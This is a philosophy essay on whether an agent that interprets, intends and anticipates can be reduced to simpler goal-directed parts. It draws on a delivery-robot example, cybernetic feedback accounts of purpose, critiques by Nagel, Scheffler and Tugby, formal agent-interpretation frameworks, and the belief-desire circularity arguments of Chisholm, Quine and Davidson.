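# Whether an Agent That Interprets, Intends and Anticipates Can Be Reduced to Simpler Goal-Directed Parts

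## What it would mean to reduce an agent to its parts

In the philosophy of mind, an agent is something that acts on what it believes and wants. People are the standard example. Agents have parts, such as nerve cells in a person or processors and motors in a machine, that do not seem to believe or want anything. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent is anything more than an organisation of such parts, partly because they use the words "reduction" and "holism" differently.

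A robot that delivers parcels in an office building might read a smudged label as "Room 12", undertake to deliver the parcel by noon, and leave early, at 11.15, because the lift is usually busy at 11.30. People in the building would readily say that the robot interpreted the label, intends to be there by noon and anticipated the queue. An engineer who examined the robot would find a camera, a program that matches shapes against letters and digits, a list of jobs with deadlines, a table of average waiting times for the lift, a route planner and some motors.

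Do any of these parts interpret, intend or anticipate? If the shape-matching program interprets the label, we still need to explain how it does so. If it does not, we need to explain how parts that interpret nothing can make up a robot that does. It may also be that the robot interprets nothing, and the people in the building say it does because that is a convenient way of talking.

### Intentionality and intending

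Interpreting, intending and anticipating are each about something. Philosophers call this property intentionality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines as the power of minds and mental states to be about, represent or stand for things, properties and states of affairs. The word goes back to the Latin *tendere* and draws on the image of a mind aimed at its objects as an archer aims at a target.

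The name "intentionality" is unfortunate because it sounds like intending, which is one particular mental state with a special role in bringing actions about. Beliefs, hopes, fears and judgements also have intentionality. The robot's undertaking to deliver by noon is an intention. Its reading of the label is about Room 12 and its forecast is about the lift, so both have intentionality, but neither is an intention.

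An attitude can be about something that doesn't exist, as when someone admires Sherlock Holmes. If builders knocked down Room 12 overnight, a robot could no longer bump into it but could still intend to deliver there. Attitudes also depend on how their objects are described. Suppose Room 12 is also where the accountants keep their biscuits. A robot that rolls towards Room 12 is then rolling towards the biscuit room, but it can intend to reach Room 12 without intending to reach the biscuit room, since it may have no information about biscuits. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) took this failure of substitution as one of two rough marks of intentional language. He spelled "Intentionality" with a capital letter to distinguish it from intending.

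States such as believing, wanting or intending that something be so are called propositional attitudes. In "Ava believes that Lionel Jospin is a Socialist", the words after "that" give the content, which is what the belief represents as being the case, and "believes" names the attitude Ava takes to it. The same content can go with different attitudes. In *Holism*, Block (1998) compares the belief that one will win the lottery with the desire that one will win it. The two have the same content, but only the belief leads to test-driving a Ferrari. In the robot, the content that the parcel is in Room 12 by noon could be a target in the job list, a forecast in the route planner or an entry in the delivery log. If the robot processed its targets as log entries, it would never leave the depot, because it would treat the parcels as already delivered.

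### Subsystems and decomposition

A subsystem is a part of a system with its own task, which can be described separately from the rest. Atkinson (1998), in *Wholes and Their Parts in Cognitive Psychology*, gives the example of the circuit board in a CD player, and the CD player is itself a subsystem of a hi-fi. Decomposition means explaining what a whole can do by the organised activities of its parts. A reductionist about agents hopes to decompose the robot, or a person, into simpler goal-directed subsystems, such as a controller that uses feedback to hold a wheel at a set speed, and to keep decomposing those until the remaining parts have no mind at all.

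Which parts count as elementary is partly a matter of choice. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) observed that some astronomers treat whole stars as elementary, while biologists may stop at the cell, the protein molecule or the amino acid residue. Similarly, someone writing a route planner can treat the motor as elementary, even though a mechanic repairing it would need to consider its components.

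Dividing an agent's task into steps is different from dividing the agent into parts. Atkinson calls the first capacity analysis, and his example is baking a cake, which breaks down into steps such as measuring the ingredients and mixing them. The baker does all of these things, and we learn nothing about the baker's brain from the list. In the same way, "deliver the parcel" breaks down into reading the label, calling the lift and finding the door, which are all still tasks of the whole robot. Componential analysis looks for the parts whose activities give the whole its capacity. One can identify these parts by function, drawing boxes for what gets done and arrows for what passes between them, or by material structure. The two maps need not match. For example, the box marked "estimate the lift queue" might correspond to a few lines of code on each of three chips.

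### Three senses of reduction

To reduce one kind of fact to another is, roughly, to show that facts of the first kind are nothing beyond facts of the second. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart said that what reduces does not exist "over and above" what it reduces to. Usually, the thing reduced still exists. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* points out, if thoughts reduce to brain states and brain states are real, then thoughts are real too. By contrast, the oxygen theory replaced phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning bodies gave off, and implied that no such substance exists.

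Definitional reduction requires a translation. Rudolf Carnap, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism*, called an object reducible to others if one can transform all statements about it into statements about them. To reduce the robot this way, someone would have to state what "it intends to deliver by noon" means in words for movements, circuits and signals, without using "wants" or "expects".

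Reduction by explanation requires explaining why the whole does what it does. The robot's early start reduces in this sense if the lift table, the clock, the job list and the planner, connected as they are, account for it. The philosopher of science Carl Craver says that this type of explanation of a whole appeals to "the organized activities and interactions of its components". Craver refuses to call such explanations reductive, while William Bechtel and Kenneth Schaffner seem to allow that they can be, but this disagreement is at least partly about the meaning of "reductive".

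Reduction by identity is the claim that two things we took to be distinct are one thing, for example that the robot's intention to deliver by noon is a certain state of its memory. Token identity is the weaker version, on which this robot's intention this morning is this particular memory state. Type identity is the stronger claim that intending to deliver by noon is the same kind of physical state wherever it occurs. Another manufacturer's robots might have the same intention but store the deadline in a quite different way. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. It counts against type identity but not token identity, and it was the main reason most philosophers gave up type identity for mental states.

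One of these reductions can succeed where another fails. Smart held that sensations are brain processes, but in the same paper he denied that statements about sensations can be translated into statements about brain processes. He thought people discover the identity by observation, not by reflecting on the meaning of "ache". If Smart is right, reduction by identity succeeds here even though reduction by definition fails. Likewise, an engineer might explain every early start the robot makes without having any sentence that means the same as "it anticipated the queue".

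An identity statement can also leave the identity itself unexplained. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that "heat is mean molecular motion" lets physicists derive the laws of heat from the laws of moving molecules, but doesn't explain why heat should be that motion. He proposed first describing a thing by its role and then looking for whatever plays that role. The robot's intention might be described as whatever starts the journey in good time, persists if a corridor is blocked and ends on delivery, and the engineer would then search the machine for something that does all this. Some philosophers identify a mental state with whatever plays its role, so they would say that the intention is an entry in the job list. Others would not, because they identify the state with the property of having something that plays the role.

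Two things can be reliably correlated without being identical. By the Wiedemann-Franz law, the ratio of a metal's thermal conductivity to its electrical conductivity is proportional to temperature, so anyone who knows the temperature can calculate one conductivity from the other. Yet nobody concludes that conducting heat is the same as conducting electricity. Similarly, if a lamp on the robot's case lit up whenever the robot had a deadline to meet, the light would always indicate the robot's intention, but it would not be that intention.

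### Three kinds of holism

"Holism" is the usual name for the opposition, but it covers claims that have little to do with each other.

Attitude holism is the thesis that one can ascribe a belief, a desire or a meaning only together with many others. The robot can expect a queue at 11.30 only if it also has some information about what the lift is for, what time it is and where the parcel has to go. Donald Davidson is most associated with the thesis, but Dennett also wrote that ascriptions of belief and desire "must be interdependent". An early start is evidence that the robot expects a queue, but only if we assume that it wants to arrive by noon. Block states a stronger version, on which a belief's place in a whole web of beliefs fixes its content. He contrasts this with atomism, which says that a belief has its content independently of its relations to other beliefs, and with molecularism,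 which says that a small part of the web is enough to fix it.

The whole-agent thesis says that psychological predicates, such as "interprets", apply to the agent and not to its parts. If anything read the label this morning, it was the robot, not its shape-matching program. The neuroscientist Bennett and the philosopher Hacker defend the thesis for human beings and other animals in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006). As analogies, they note that a clock keeps time but its fusée (the cone-shaped pulley that evens out the pull of the spring) does not, and that an aeroplane flies but its engines do not. They call the error of ascribing psychological predicates to the brain the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. Smit and Hacker, in *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy*, add that the error is strictly a misapplied predicate,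 since a fallacy proper is an invalid argument. Bennett and Hacker would not accept the robot as an agent. They think it is a mistake to say that a computer literally calculates or remembers, but a different mistake, because a computer is not a part of an animal. One can hold the whole-agent thesis without agreeing with them about machines.

Organisational holism is the thesis that what a system does depends on its organisation in a way that studying its parts separately does not capture. Someone who tested the robot's clock, lift table and planner separately would not find the early start in any of them, and if the same lift table fed only a monthly maintenance report, the robot would set off later and be late. The robot's weight, by contrast, is the same however its parts are arranged. Wimsatt (2022), in *Aggregativity*, reports that most scientists call a property of a system emergent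 if it depends on how the parts are organised, and notes that this is consistent with reduction. Simon described a practical difficulty: even for someone who knows the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction, inferring what the whole will do may not be trivial, and so "an in-principle reductionist may be at the same time a pragmatic holist".

One can accept any of these and reject another. Bennett and Hacker insist that only the whole clock keeps time, but also that keeping time is a wholly mechanical process. A clockmaker could agree and still explain the timekeeping completely by springs and gears, so the whole-agent thesis does not by itself block reduction by explanation. An engineer might think that the robot's early start depends on how its parts are connected, yet seriously say that the planner decided when to leave. That engineer accepts organisational holism and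 rejects the whole-agent thesis. An atomist about content, who thinks the robot's forecast is about the lift because of some direct link between the two, can still say that the forecast belongs only to the robot as a whole. And someone who credits the planner with beliefs of its own may still think that it cannot have any one of them without having others.

### Three ways of predicting a machine

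Dennett's 1971 paper introduced a way of talking about beliefs and desires that puts off the question of what they are. His example is a chess-playing computer whose opponent wants to predict its next move. The opponent could take what Dennett called the physical stance and work from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle but take absurdly long, and in practice people keep the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that an unplugged machine will do nothing. From the design stance, the opponent would follow the program and assume that every part does its job. These parts can be large or small, from strategy-generators and multipliers to transistors and switches.

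By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. The remaining option was to ask which move would be most rational, given the goals and rules of chess and the information the machine had about the position. This is the intentional stance, in which we treat the system as a rational agent, ascribe beliefs and desires to it and work out what it ought to do given them. Its predictions are precarious because they can fail even when every part works, if the design is not optimal, whereas a design-stance prediction fails if a part malfunctions.

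All three stances can be used to predict what the delivery robot will do. Someone who knows that its battery is flat can predict that it will stay where it is. A programmer who knows that it subtracts the expected travel time from the deadline can predict that it will leave at 11.15. Someone in the corridor who knows nothing about the program can also predict that it will leave early, by assuming that it wants to arrive by noon and expects a queue.

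Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict in this last way. The definition leaves open whether the system really has beliefs, and he thought calling them "belief-analogues" would change none of the predictions. But a system must do more than store information to qualify. A sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English has the information in it only in a weak sense, as would a robot that carried the lift table but couldn't use it. Dennett did not think the intentional stance explained intelligence, because it assumes rationality. A theory that stops there leaves a homunculus, a little man, hidden somewhere in the system, so he wanted theorists to move on to the design stance wherever they could.

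The definition doesn't limit the stance to whole agents. One could take it towards the route planner alone, treating it as having the goal of a short trip and some information about corridors, and might predict its output rather well. Dennett later went further and held that one part of a person's brain can "sort of believe" something, for example that a nearby door is open. Bennett and Hacker reply that a child can show a rudimentary belief by toddling over to look under the sofa for the cat, and that no part of a brain can do anything like that.

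## Goal-directed behaviour without a mind

Reducing an agent to simpler goal-directed parts requires an account of goal-directedness that doesn't mention beliefs or desires. Otherwise the reduction would only explain the agent's beliefs and desires by those of its parts. The best-known proposal is that whether a thing has a goal depends on how it behaves, or on how its parts control what it does, so a machine with no mind can have one.

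The proposal goes back to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a short essay by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. The essay helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

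### Purpose as feedback

Rosenblueth and colleagues considered only what an object takes in and what it does to its surroundings, not its internal structure. They called active behaviour purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in this sense. A clock's makers had a purpose, but its behaviour is not purposeful because its hands move in an orderly way without heading for any final condition.

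They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, and used the idea of negative feedback to be more precise. An object has negative feedback if the gap between its present state and the goal controls its behaviour in a way that reduces the gap. For example, the delivery robot's wheel controller measures the wheel's speed, compares it with the set speed, and cuts the current to the motor if the wheel is too fast. By contrast, a snake that strikes at a frog probably gets no feedback during the strike, because the movement is over before nerve signals could travel from its eye to its brain and on to its muscles.

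Some behaviour with feedback is predictive. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be. Rosenblueth and colleagues called this first-order prediction, because the cat extrapolates one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a bow is of a higher order still. They suggested that people might differ from other mammals partly in the order of prediction they can reach.

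Explanations by purpose, also called teleological explanations, were distrusted in science because they seemed to need a cause that comes after its effect. Feedback removes this difficulty. The wheel controller cuts the current because of the error it measures now, and it would do so even if the wheel never reached the set speed.

### A heater with numbers

Suppose a unit that can heat or cool a room measures the temperature once a minute and then changes it by a fixed fraction *k* of the error, which is the target minus the current temperature. Each minute, the new error is (1 − *k*) times the old one. With a target of 20°C and *k* = 0.5, a room that starts at 12°C warms to 16, 18, 19 and 19.5. If someone then briefly opens a window and the temperature drops to 14, it rises to 17, 18.5 and 19.25. A room that starts at 26 cools to 23 and then 21.5.

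Feedback can also increase the error. With *k* = 2.5, each error is 1.5 times as large as the last and in the opposite direction, so a room at 18 goes to 23, then 15.5, then 26.75. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

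Suppose *k* is 0.5 again and an open window cools the room by 2 degrees every minute. The temperature falls from 20 to 18, 17, 16.5 and 16.25, and settles at 16, where the unit adds as much heat as the window lets out. If someone warms the room to 19, it drifts back to 16. A person who watched only the thermometer would conclude that the goal was 16, although the dial is set to 20.

### Persistence, plasticity and independent variables

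The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel worked out the most careful version of the proposal in the 1960s and 1970s. He said that goal-directed behaviour is plastic and persistent. It is plastic if the system can reach the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes, as the heater does from 12 and from 26. It is persistent if the system makes up for disturbances that would otherwise have prevented that outcome, as the heater does after the gust from the window.

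Tugby's *Teleology* reconstructs Nagel's formal definition of goal-directedness. Suppose a system is in some state G, and a change in any one of the components that matter to G would take the system out of G if the others stayed the same. The system is directed towards G if, when one of these components does change, the others change in a way that keeps the system in G or brings it back. Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90 per cent because the kidneys, muscles and skin adjust when it rises or falls. The definition doesn't refer to wants or purposes, and it allows for degrees of goal-directedness, since some systems can cope with a wider range of changes than others.

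Nagel also required that the components be independent of each other. In a steam engine with a Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms rises as the engine speeds up and partly closes the steam valve. If an engineer disconnects the governor, the arms can turn at any speed, whatever the engine is doing. A ball in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push, but its position and the restoring force are not independent, because the laws of mechanics determine the force at each position.

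The biologist Ernst Mayr held instead that a process is goal-directed if a programme guides it to an end point, and he thought natural selection had produced such programmes in DNA. Nagel objected that the knee jerk would then be goal-directed, and that we judge whether something has a goal by watching it, not by inspecting its programme. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) replies that the second objection confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how we find out that it is. This reply seems right, and it applies to the heater with the open window, where the temperature's behaviour is evidence about the goal but can mislead us.

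### Pendulums and compasses

Critics soon said that the analysis covers far too much. Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that the 1943 definition of behaviour, as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, applies even to a static object if other things move around it. He also used the example of a pendulum that is disturbed by a gust of wind and swings less and less widely until it hangs at its lowest point again. By the tests of plasticity and persistence, the pendulum has the goal of hanging straight down.

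Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, apparently accepted that a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel are purposeful. On this view, a pendulum has a goal to a very slight degree, because it copes with very few kinds of disturbance. Nagel instead excluded such cases with his independence requirement, and others have excluded them by requiring negative feedback, which a pendulum lacks.

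Someone who wants to decompose an agent can accept either reply, because the parts at the bottom are meant to be mindless and so can have something in common with a pendulum. But then calling a part goal-directed in this sense does not yet bring it closer to having a mind.

### The cat at the empty mouse hole

In 1963 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a harder problem, that of a cat crouching in front of a mouse hole when there is no mouse. The cat's goal is to catch a mouse, but it cannot be getting feedback from one that isn't there, and there are no alternative routes to catching it. Scheffler also raised what he called the difficulty of multiple goals. Since nothing comes out of the hole, the crouching is consistent with the cat being after a mouse, but also with it being after a bird.

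The obvious reply is that the cat would chase a mouse if one appeared, and would keep chasing if it dodged. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, thinks this approach is the best hope for a reductive account, but he collects counterexamples to it. Suppose that, as the mouse appeared, the owner would offer the cat salmon, which it much prefers. The cat would then not chase the mouse, even though its goal now is to catch one. Scheffler himself noted that the cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, though it is not crouching there for cream. A bird of prey that always misjudges its strike would reliably wound its victims without killing them, although its goal is to kill.

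Adding that the cat would catch the mouse if nothing interfered requires saying what counts as interference. Nobody can list every possible interference in advance, and defining it as whatever stops the cat from reaching its goal makes the account circular. Tugby compares this difficulty with the long and mostly unsuccessful effort to define fragility by what a glass would do if struck. He suggests that goal-directedness, like fragility on some views, may be a real power of a thing that no statement about what it would do can replace. That would give the cat a definite goal, but it would not explain how a cat or a heater comes to have such a power, which is the purpose of a decomposition.

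Another reply is that a system's goal is whatever the system represents as its goal. Fred Adams and others proposed that feedback systems compare their state with an internal representation of the target, not with the target itself. This handles the heater with the open window fairly well, because the dial is still set to 20 when the room is stuck at 16. It also handles the robot that sets off for Room 12 after builders have demolished the room, since Room 12 is still on its job list. But we then need to explain what makes a dial setting or a list entry stand for a temperature or a room, and that is a question about intentionality. Tugby doubts that anything as simple as a thermostat literally represents its goal.

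The same problem has recurred in AI research. MacDermott and colleagues proposed measuring how goal-directed a system is by how well one can predict its choices by assuming that it maximises some quantity. Their example is a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, consider the maze without the cheese. Every path is then equally good, so the measure can't distinguish a mouse that searches for cheese from one that wanders at random. They also ask how specifically to describe the goal. The mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger, and these descriptions predict different behaviour only in situations that a small maze doesn't contain.

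### Purposes and mechanisms

The philosopher Charles Taylor objected to the whole reductive project in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964). He argued that to explain an action by its purpose is to say that it happened because the goal required it in the circumstances. Such an explanation doesn't require a future event to act on the present. But Taylor thought that if people and animals really are purposive, then explanations of this form are basic, with no deeper explanation in terms of mechanisms without goals. On this view, an engineer who traced the robot's early start to a clock and a lift table would have shown that the robot had no purpose in leaving early.

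Boden (1970), in *Intentionality and Physical Systems*, argues that behaviour can have a causal account even if psychological language cannot be reduced to physiological language. Philosophers often claimed both that this reduction is impossible and that, where a psychological explanation is appropriate, no adequate causal account of the same behaviour can underlie it. Boden accepts that the psychological and physical descriptions are logically distinct and that neither translates into the other. But she holds that a psychological subject is, under another description, a purely physical system of a certain sort, and that one can explain the features of its intentionality by showing that they depend entirely on physical processes.

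Boden gives up reduction by definition but keeps reduction by explanation, as the previous section used those terms. Charles Taylor's argument also depends on the premise that two explanations of one event must compete, which Boden gives good reason to doubt.

### When a goal explanation adds something

*Folk-Psychological Explanations*, by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, offers a test for whether to mention goals when a mechanism already explains everything the robot does. A goal explanation is legitimate only if it brings together a class of cases that no single mechanistic generalisation covers.

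Bennett concludes that explaining a thermostat's behaviour by a goal, such as keeping the room close to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, may be instructive but is false. The thermostat's switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, and this description covers exactly the same cases without mentioning a goal. He says the same about a chameleon catching flies, if one simple mechanism links the position of the fly to the movement of the tongue. The case is different for an animal that gets food by digging, climbing, swimming or keeping still, in response to many different sights, smells and sounds. Each of these situations gives the animal evidence that a certain movement will get it food, and no description of the sights, smells and sounds themselves would pick out the same situations.

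The test gives different results for different parts of the robot's behaviour. Its early start, taken alone, fails because one rule covers every case, which is to subtract the expected travel time from the deadline. But suppose the robot also takes the ramp when the lift breaks down, turns back from a wet floor, and waits by a locked door until someone comes past with a key. A smudged label, a silent lift and a shiny floor have nothing in common as camera images or sounds. They belong together because each is evidence about how to get the parcel to Room 12, so explaining the behaviour by its goal adds something.

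Bennett's test concerns whether the inputs fall under one sensory kind, so the first robot can pass even though, as an engineer might object, the same route planner runs in all these cases. Suppose a second robot behaves in the same way only because someone has fitted a radio beacon at every turning and it always rolls towards the strongest signal. To people in the corridor the two robots would look alike, but the second would fail the test because it always responds to the same kind of input.

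Christopher Peacocke objected that this view implies a creature with only one way of catching flies cannot be acting on thoughts and wants. Bennett accepts this consequence if the creature makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, and thinks intuition supports him. A creature that responds to many different clues passes his test. Donald Davidson worried that an animal could lose its beliefs because a scientist discovered a mechanism. Bennett replies that the test depends on whether a single mechanism exists, not on whether anyone knows about it. He also treats passing as a matter of degree, with many cases in between where talk of goals is "permissible but not very good".

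### Whether goals are in the system or in the description

Bennett's test relies on facts about the system, but it justifies goal explanations partly by the kind of understanding they give us. Okasha points out that Nagel and Mayr both took for granted that goal-directedness is an objective property. People could instead be projecting it onto nature, either by mistake or as a useful device.

One reason to suspect that observers project goals onto a system is that whether it seems to have one can depend on where they draw its boundary. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, uses the example of a gas in two chambers, with a demon at the door between them who lets molecules through only from right to left. Wherever the molecules start, they end up on the left, so the gas seems to have the goal of shrinking. If the observer counts the demon and its memory as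 part of the system, the apparent goal disappears, because the memory still records where each molecule was and the many starting points no longer lead to one final state. Another reason is that goals are easy to find. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) gives the example of a rock, which one can describe as having the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. Some further principle is needed to pick out the meaningful goals.

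Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, state exact conditions for interpreting a machine with inputs, outputs and internal states as an agent. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the state of the world directly.) An interpretation assigns each internal state a belief, which is a set of probabilities for the possible states of some outside world. It also includes a model of how that world works and a reward for each combination of world state and action. The interpretation is consistent if it meets two conditions. First, whenever an input changes the machine's internal state, the new state's belief must follow from the old belief and the input by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities on new evidence. Second, each output must be the best action given the belief and the rewards.

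Their worked example is a machine that stores a number between 0 and 1. It gives output 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise. Biehl and Virgo read the number as the probability, for the machine, that a two-state world is in state 1. Suppose that the number is 0, so that on this reading the machine is certain of state 2. It gives output 1, receives input 1, and its update rule changes the number to 0.25. According to the model in the interpretation, output 1 moves the world from state 2 to state 1 half of the time, and input 1 then has a probability of 0.2 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2. Bayes' theorem gives

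(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25,

which is exactly the number the machine now stores. The same agreement holds for every other number and input, and the outputs are the best ones for the rewards in the example.

Biehl and Virgo require only that a machine's beliefs and actions be consistent with each other, so it can count as an agent even if its picture of its surroundings is wholly mistaken. The two-state world, for example, need not exist. The theory therefore covers the cat at the empty hole, since its crouching can be the best action in a world that contains a mouse.

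McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ignore a system's internal states and consider only how it would respond to every possible series of inputs. They describe its goal and beliefs together as an imagined environment that sends a success signal the system never sees. One may attribute that environment to the system if its behaviour maximises the chance of at least one success there. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

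On this definition every system has at least one reading. For example, if success is certain whatever the system does, any behaviour is as good as any other. Requiring the behaviour to be the only best one for some environment is more demanding, but it still doesn't single out real agents, since even a rock meets this condition. McGregor and colleagues prove that the systems that meet it are exactly the deterministic ones, meaning those whose inputs fix their outputs. For any such system, one can imagine an environment in which any departure from what it actually does makes success impossible.

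Several readings can fit one system because a change in the goal can make up for a change in the beliefs. If the robot leaves at 11.15, it may aim to arrive by noon and expect a ten-minute queue, or it may aim to arrive by 11.50 and expect no queue. Further observation may rule out one of these readings, for instance if the robot leaves at the same time on a day when it has information that the lift is free. But many readings remain even when the observer knows how the system would respond to everything, as McGregor and colleagues assume.

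They acknowledge that their framework doesn't rank the permitted readings, whereas Dennett thought the intentional stance was far more productive for some systems than for others. They also acknowledge that it doesn't distinguish believing that there are seven biscuits in a jar from believing that the square of their number is 49, so it misses how attitudes depend on the way their objects are described. Bennett's test could help choose between readings. Saying that a rock believes it must do exactly what it does, or fail, only adds "believes" to the mechanical description, and doesn't group any cases that the mechanical description leaves separate.

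Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, distinguish more clearly between the system's role and the observer's. The observer chooses a "good set", the conditions that should hold, such as a room temperature between 19 and 21°C. The system is a good regulator for that set if there are starting conditions from which it and its surroundings stay within the set for ever. They prove that an observer can then interpret the system as having beliefs about its environment and updating them, though the beliefs may be trivial. Another observer might choose a different set and attribute different beliefs to the system.

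The heater described earlier is a good regulator for 19 to 21 degrees when the window is shut. When the window is open, the temperature ends up close to 16 whether it starts above or below, so the heater is a good regulator for 15 to 17 degrees but not for 19 to 21. The observer, or whoever set the dial, can choose which range to call the goal, but they don't decide whether the room stays in that range.

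## Why beliefs and desires cannot be defined one at a time

Several pairings of a goal with an expectation can explain the delivery robot's early start. Philosophers who wanted to define beliefs and desires by behaviour in the 1950s had the same difficulty with people, whose actions also fit more than one combination of belief and desire. Some concluded that minds are unlike anything physical, and others that talk of beliefs has no place in serious science. David Lewis later proposed defining all the mental terms together, which avoids the difficulty. Whether his method works for a whole mind depends partly on whether anyone can write down what it is to be rational.

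### The umbrella circle

Suppose Ava leaves her umbrella at home. She may believe it will not rain and want to stay dry, or she may believe it will rain and want to get wet. So we cannot define "believes it will rain" as a disposition to take an umbrella, because the belief has this effect only on people who want to stay dry. If we add "provided she wants to stay dry", the definition of the belief mentions a desire. Defining the desire raises the same problem, because wanting to stay dry makes Ava take an umbrella only if she believes it might rain.

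The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* traces this circle to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach, who both wrote about it in 1957. It calls the circle the most influential technical argument against logical behaviourism, the view that one can translate statements about minds into statements about behaviour and dispositions to behave.

Adding more conditions doesn't help, because every new condition contains another mental word. In *Mental Events* (1970), Davidson considers the proposal that a man believes there is life on Mars if he makes the sound "Yes" when someone makes the sounds "Is there life on Mars?" His sound shows what he believes only if he understands English and made the sound intentionally, in response to what the question meant.

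A behaviourist can write some exceptions into a definition without difficulty. A paralysed woman may stay still even though she wants to move, but a behaviourist can add "if able" to the definition of wanting to move, because doctors can describe a severed spinal cord without mentioning her mind. But Hilary Putnam imagined people who suppress every sign of pain for ideological reasons. To allow for them, a behaviourist would have to add "unless they think they ought to hide it", which mentions a belief.

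In *Perceiving*, Chisholm chose expectation as the attitude that would be easiest to define without mental words. He tested the definition that to expect an event is to be in a bodily state that the event would fulfil or its failure to happen would disrupt. Psychologists might explain "fulfil" as reinforcement and "disrupt" as something like shock. But suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. If he meets her but takes her for someone else, the meeting does not fulfil his state. If he meets her there but believes he is at the bus terminal, he may be surprised. If he doesn't much care about her, her absence may not disturb him. The definition therefore has to mention who Jones takes people to be, where he believes he is and whom he is looking for.

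Chisholm allowed that the definition might work for some simple expectancies in infants and animals, and that someone might yet find a way to analyse belief in terms of them. Until then, he thought, there was "some justification" for saying that intentional language is irreducible.

### Opposite conclusions from the same failure

Chisholm defended a version of a thesis from the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano. He held that we can describe everything merely physical without sentences such as "James believes there are tigers in India", which leave open whether there are any tigers in India. But to describe what people believe or want, we need either such sentences or special terms that have no use in describing anything else. Chisholm took this as support for Brentano's view that psychological phenomena differ in kind from physical ones.

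Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, accepted that we can explain intentional words only by using other intentional words, but he concluded that these words have no sound basis. He argued that when we quote someone's exact words, we report a physical event, almost as we might report a bird call. When we report that Tom said the door was open, we imagine ourselves in his state of mind and say what would come naturally to us. Our purpose in reporting his words determines how far ours may differ from them, so there is no fixed standard of accuracy. Quine thought we ascribe beliefs in the same way, even to mice.

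Quine also relied on his thesis that translation is indeterminate. He held that even if we knew everything the speakers of a foreign language are disposed to say in every situation, several conflicting translations would still fit, and no further fact would make one of them right. If so, there is often no fact about exactly what a speaker believes. Quine still used words like "believes" in daily life, but he would allow only "the physical constitution and behavior of organisms" in a description of the ultimate structure of reality.

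Neither conclusion follows from the failed definitions alone. Smart held that sensations are brain processes even though statements about sensations can't be translated into statements about brain processes, and someone could take the same view of beliefs. Quine's conclusion also depends on the indeterminacy of translation, which many people who accept the circularity in the umbrella example would reject.

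### Davidson's argument against strict laws

Davidson agreed that mental language is irreducible, but his argument is about laws. He wanted to show that no strict law, meaning one without exceptions, can link mental events with physical ones.

He begins with attitude holism, the view that we can make sense of one of Ava's beliefs only if it fits with her other beliefs and with her desires, intentions and fears, and that its content comes from its place in this pattern. Davidson supported this by considering how one would interpret a stranger from scratch, which he called radical interpretation. Suppose a traveller hears a man say "plim" whenever it rains, and guesses that "plim" means "it is raining". Then the man says "plim" under a clear sky, while water drips from a roof. He may have mistaken the drips for rain, or "plim" may mean "water is falling". The traveller can't settle either what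 the man means or what he believes without some view about the other.

Davidson next claims that the pattern has to meet a standard of rationality. The traveller can only make progress by assuming that the man is mostly consistent and mostly right about the weather. More generally, Davidson says we look for a theory on which the speaker is, as far as possible, "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". He thinks interpretation requires this, because we can call a belief mistaken only if we can say what it is about, and we could not do that for someone who was wrong about nearly everything.

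Davidson compares ascribing attitudes to measuring length. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first must be longer than the third. If someone's measurements seemed to show that the third rod was longer than the first, we might decide that the test was bad or that the rods had changed shape. We could not accept the result, because then nobody could assign lengths to the rods. Davidson thinks rationality plays a similar role in ascribing attitudes.

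This standard does not apply to physical descriptions. We explain a physical change by other physical changes and the laws that connect them, whether or not the sequence is reasonable. Suppose someone proposed a strict law that anyone in a certain brain state believes it will rain. One morning a scanner finds Ava in this state, but she hangs out her washing, packs her sunglasses and tells everyone to expect sunshine. The law implies that she believes it will rain, but everything else about her gives us reason to think she does not. If we accept the scan over this other evidence, Davidson would say that we are no longer talking about belief.

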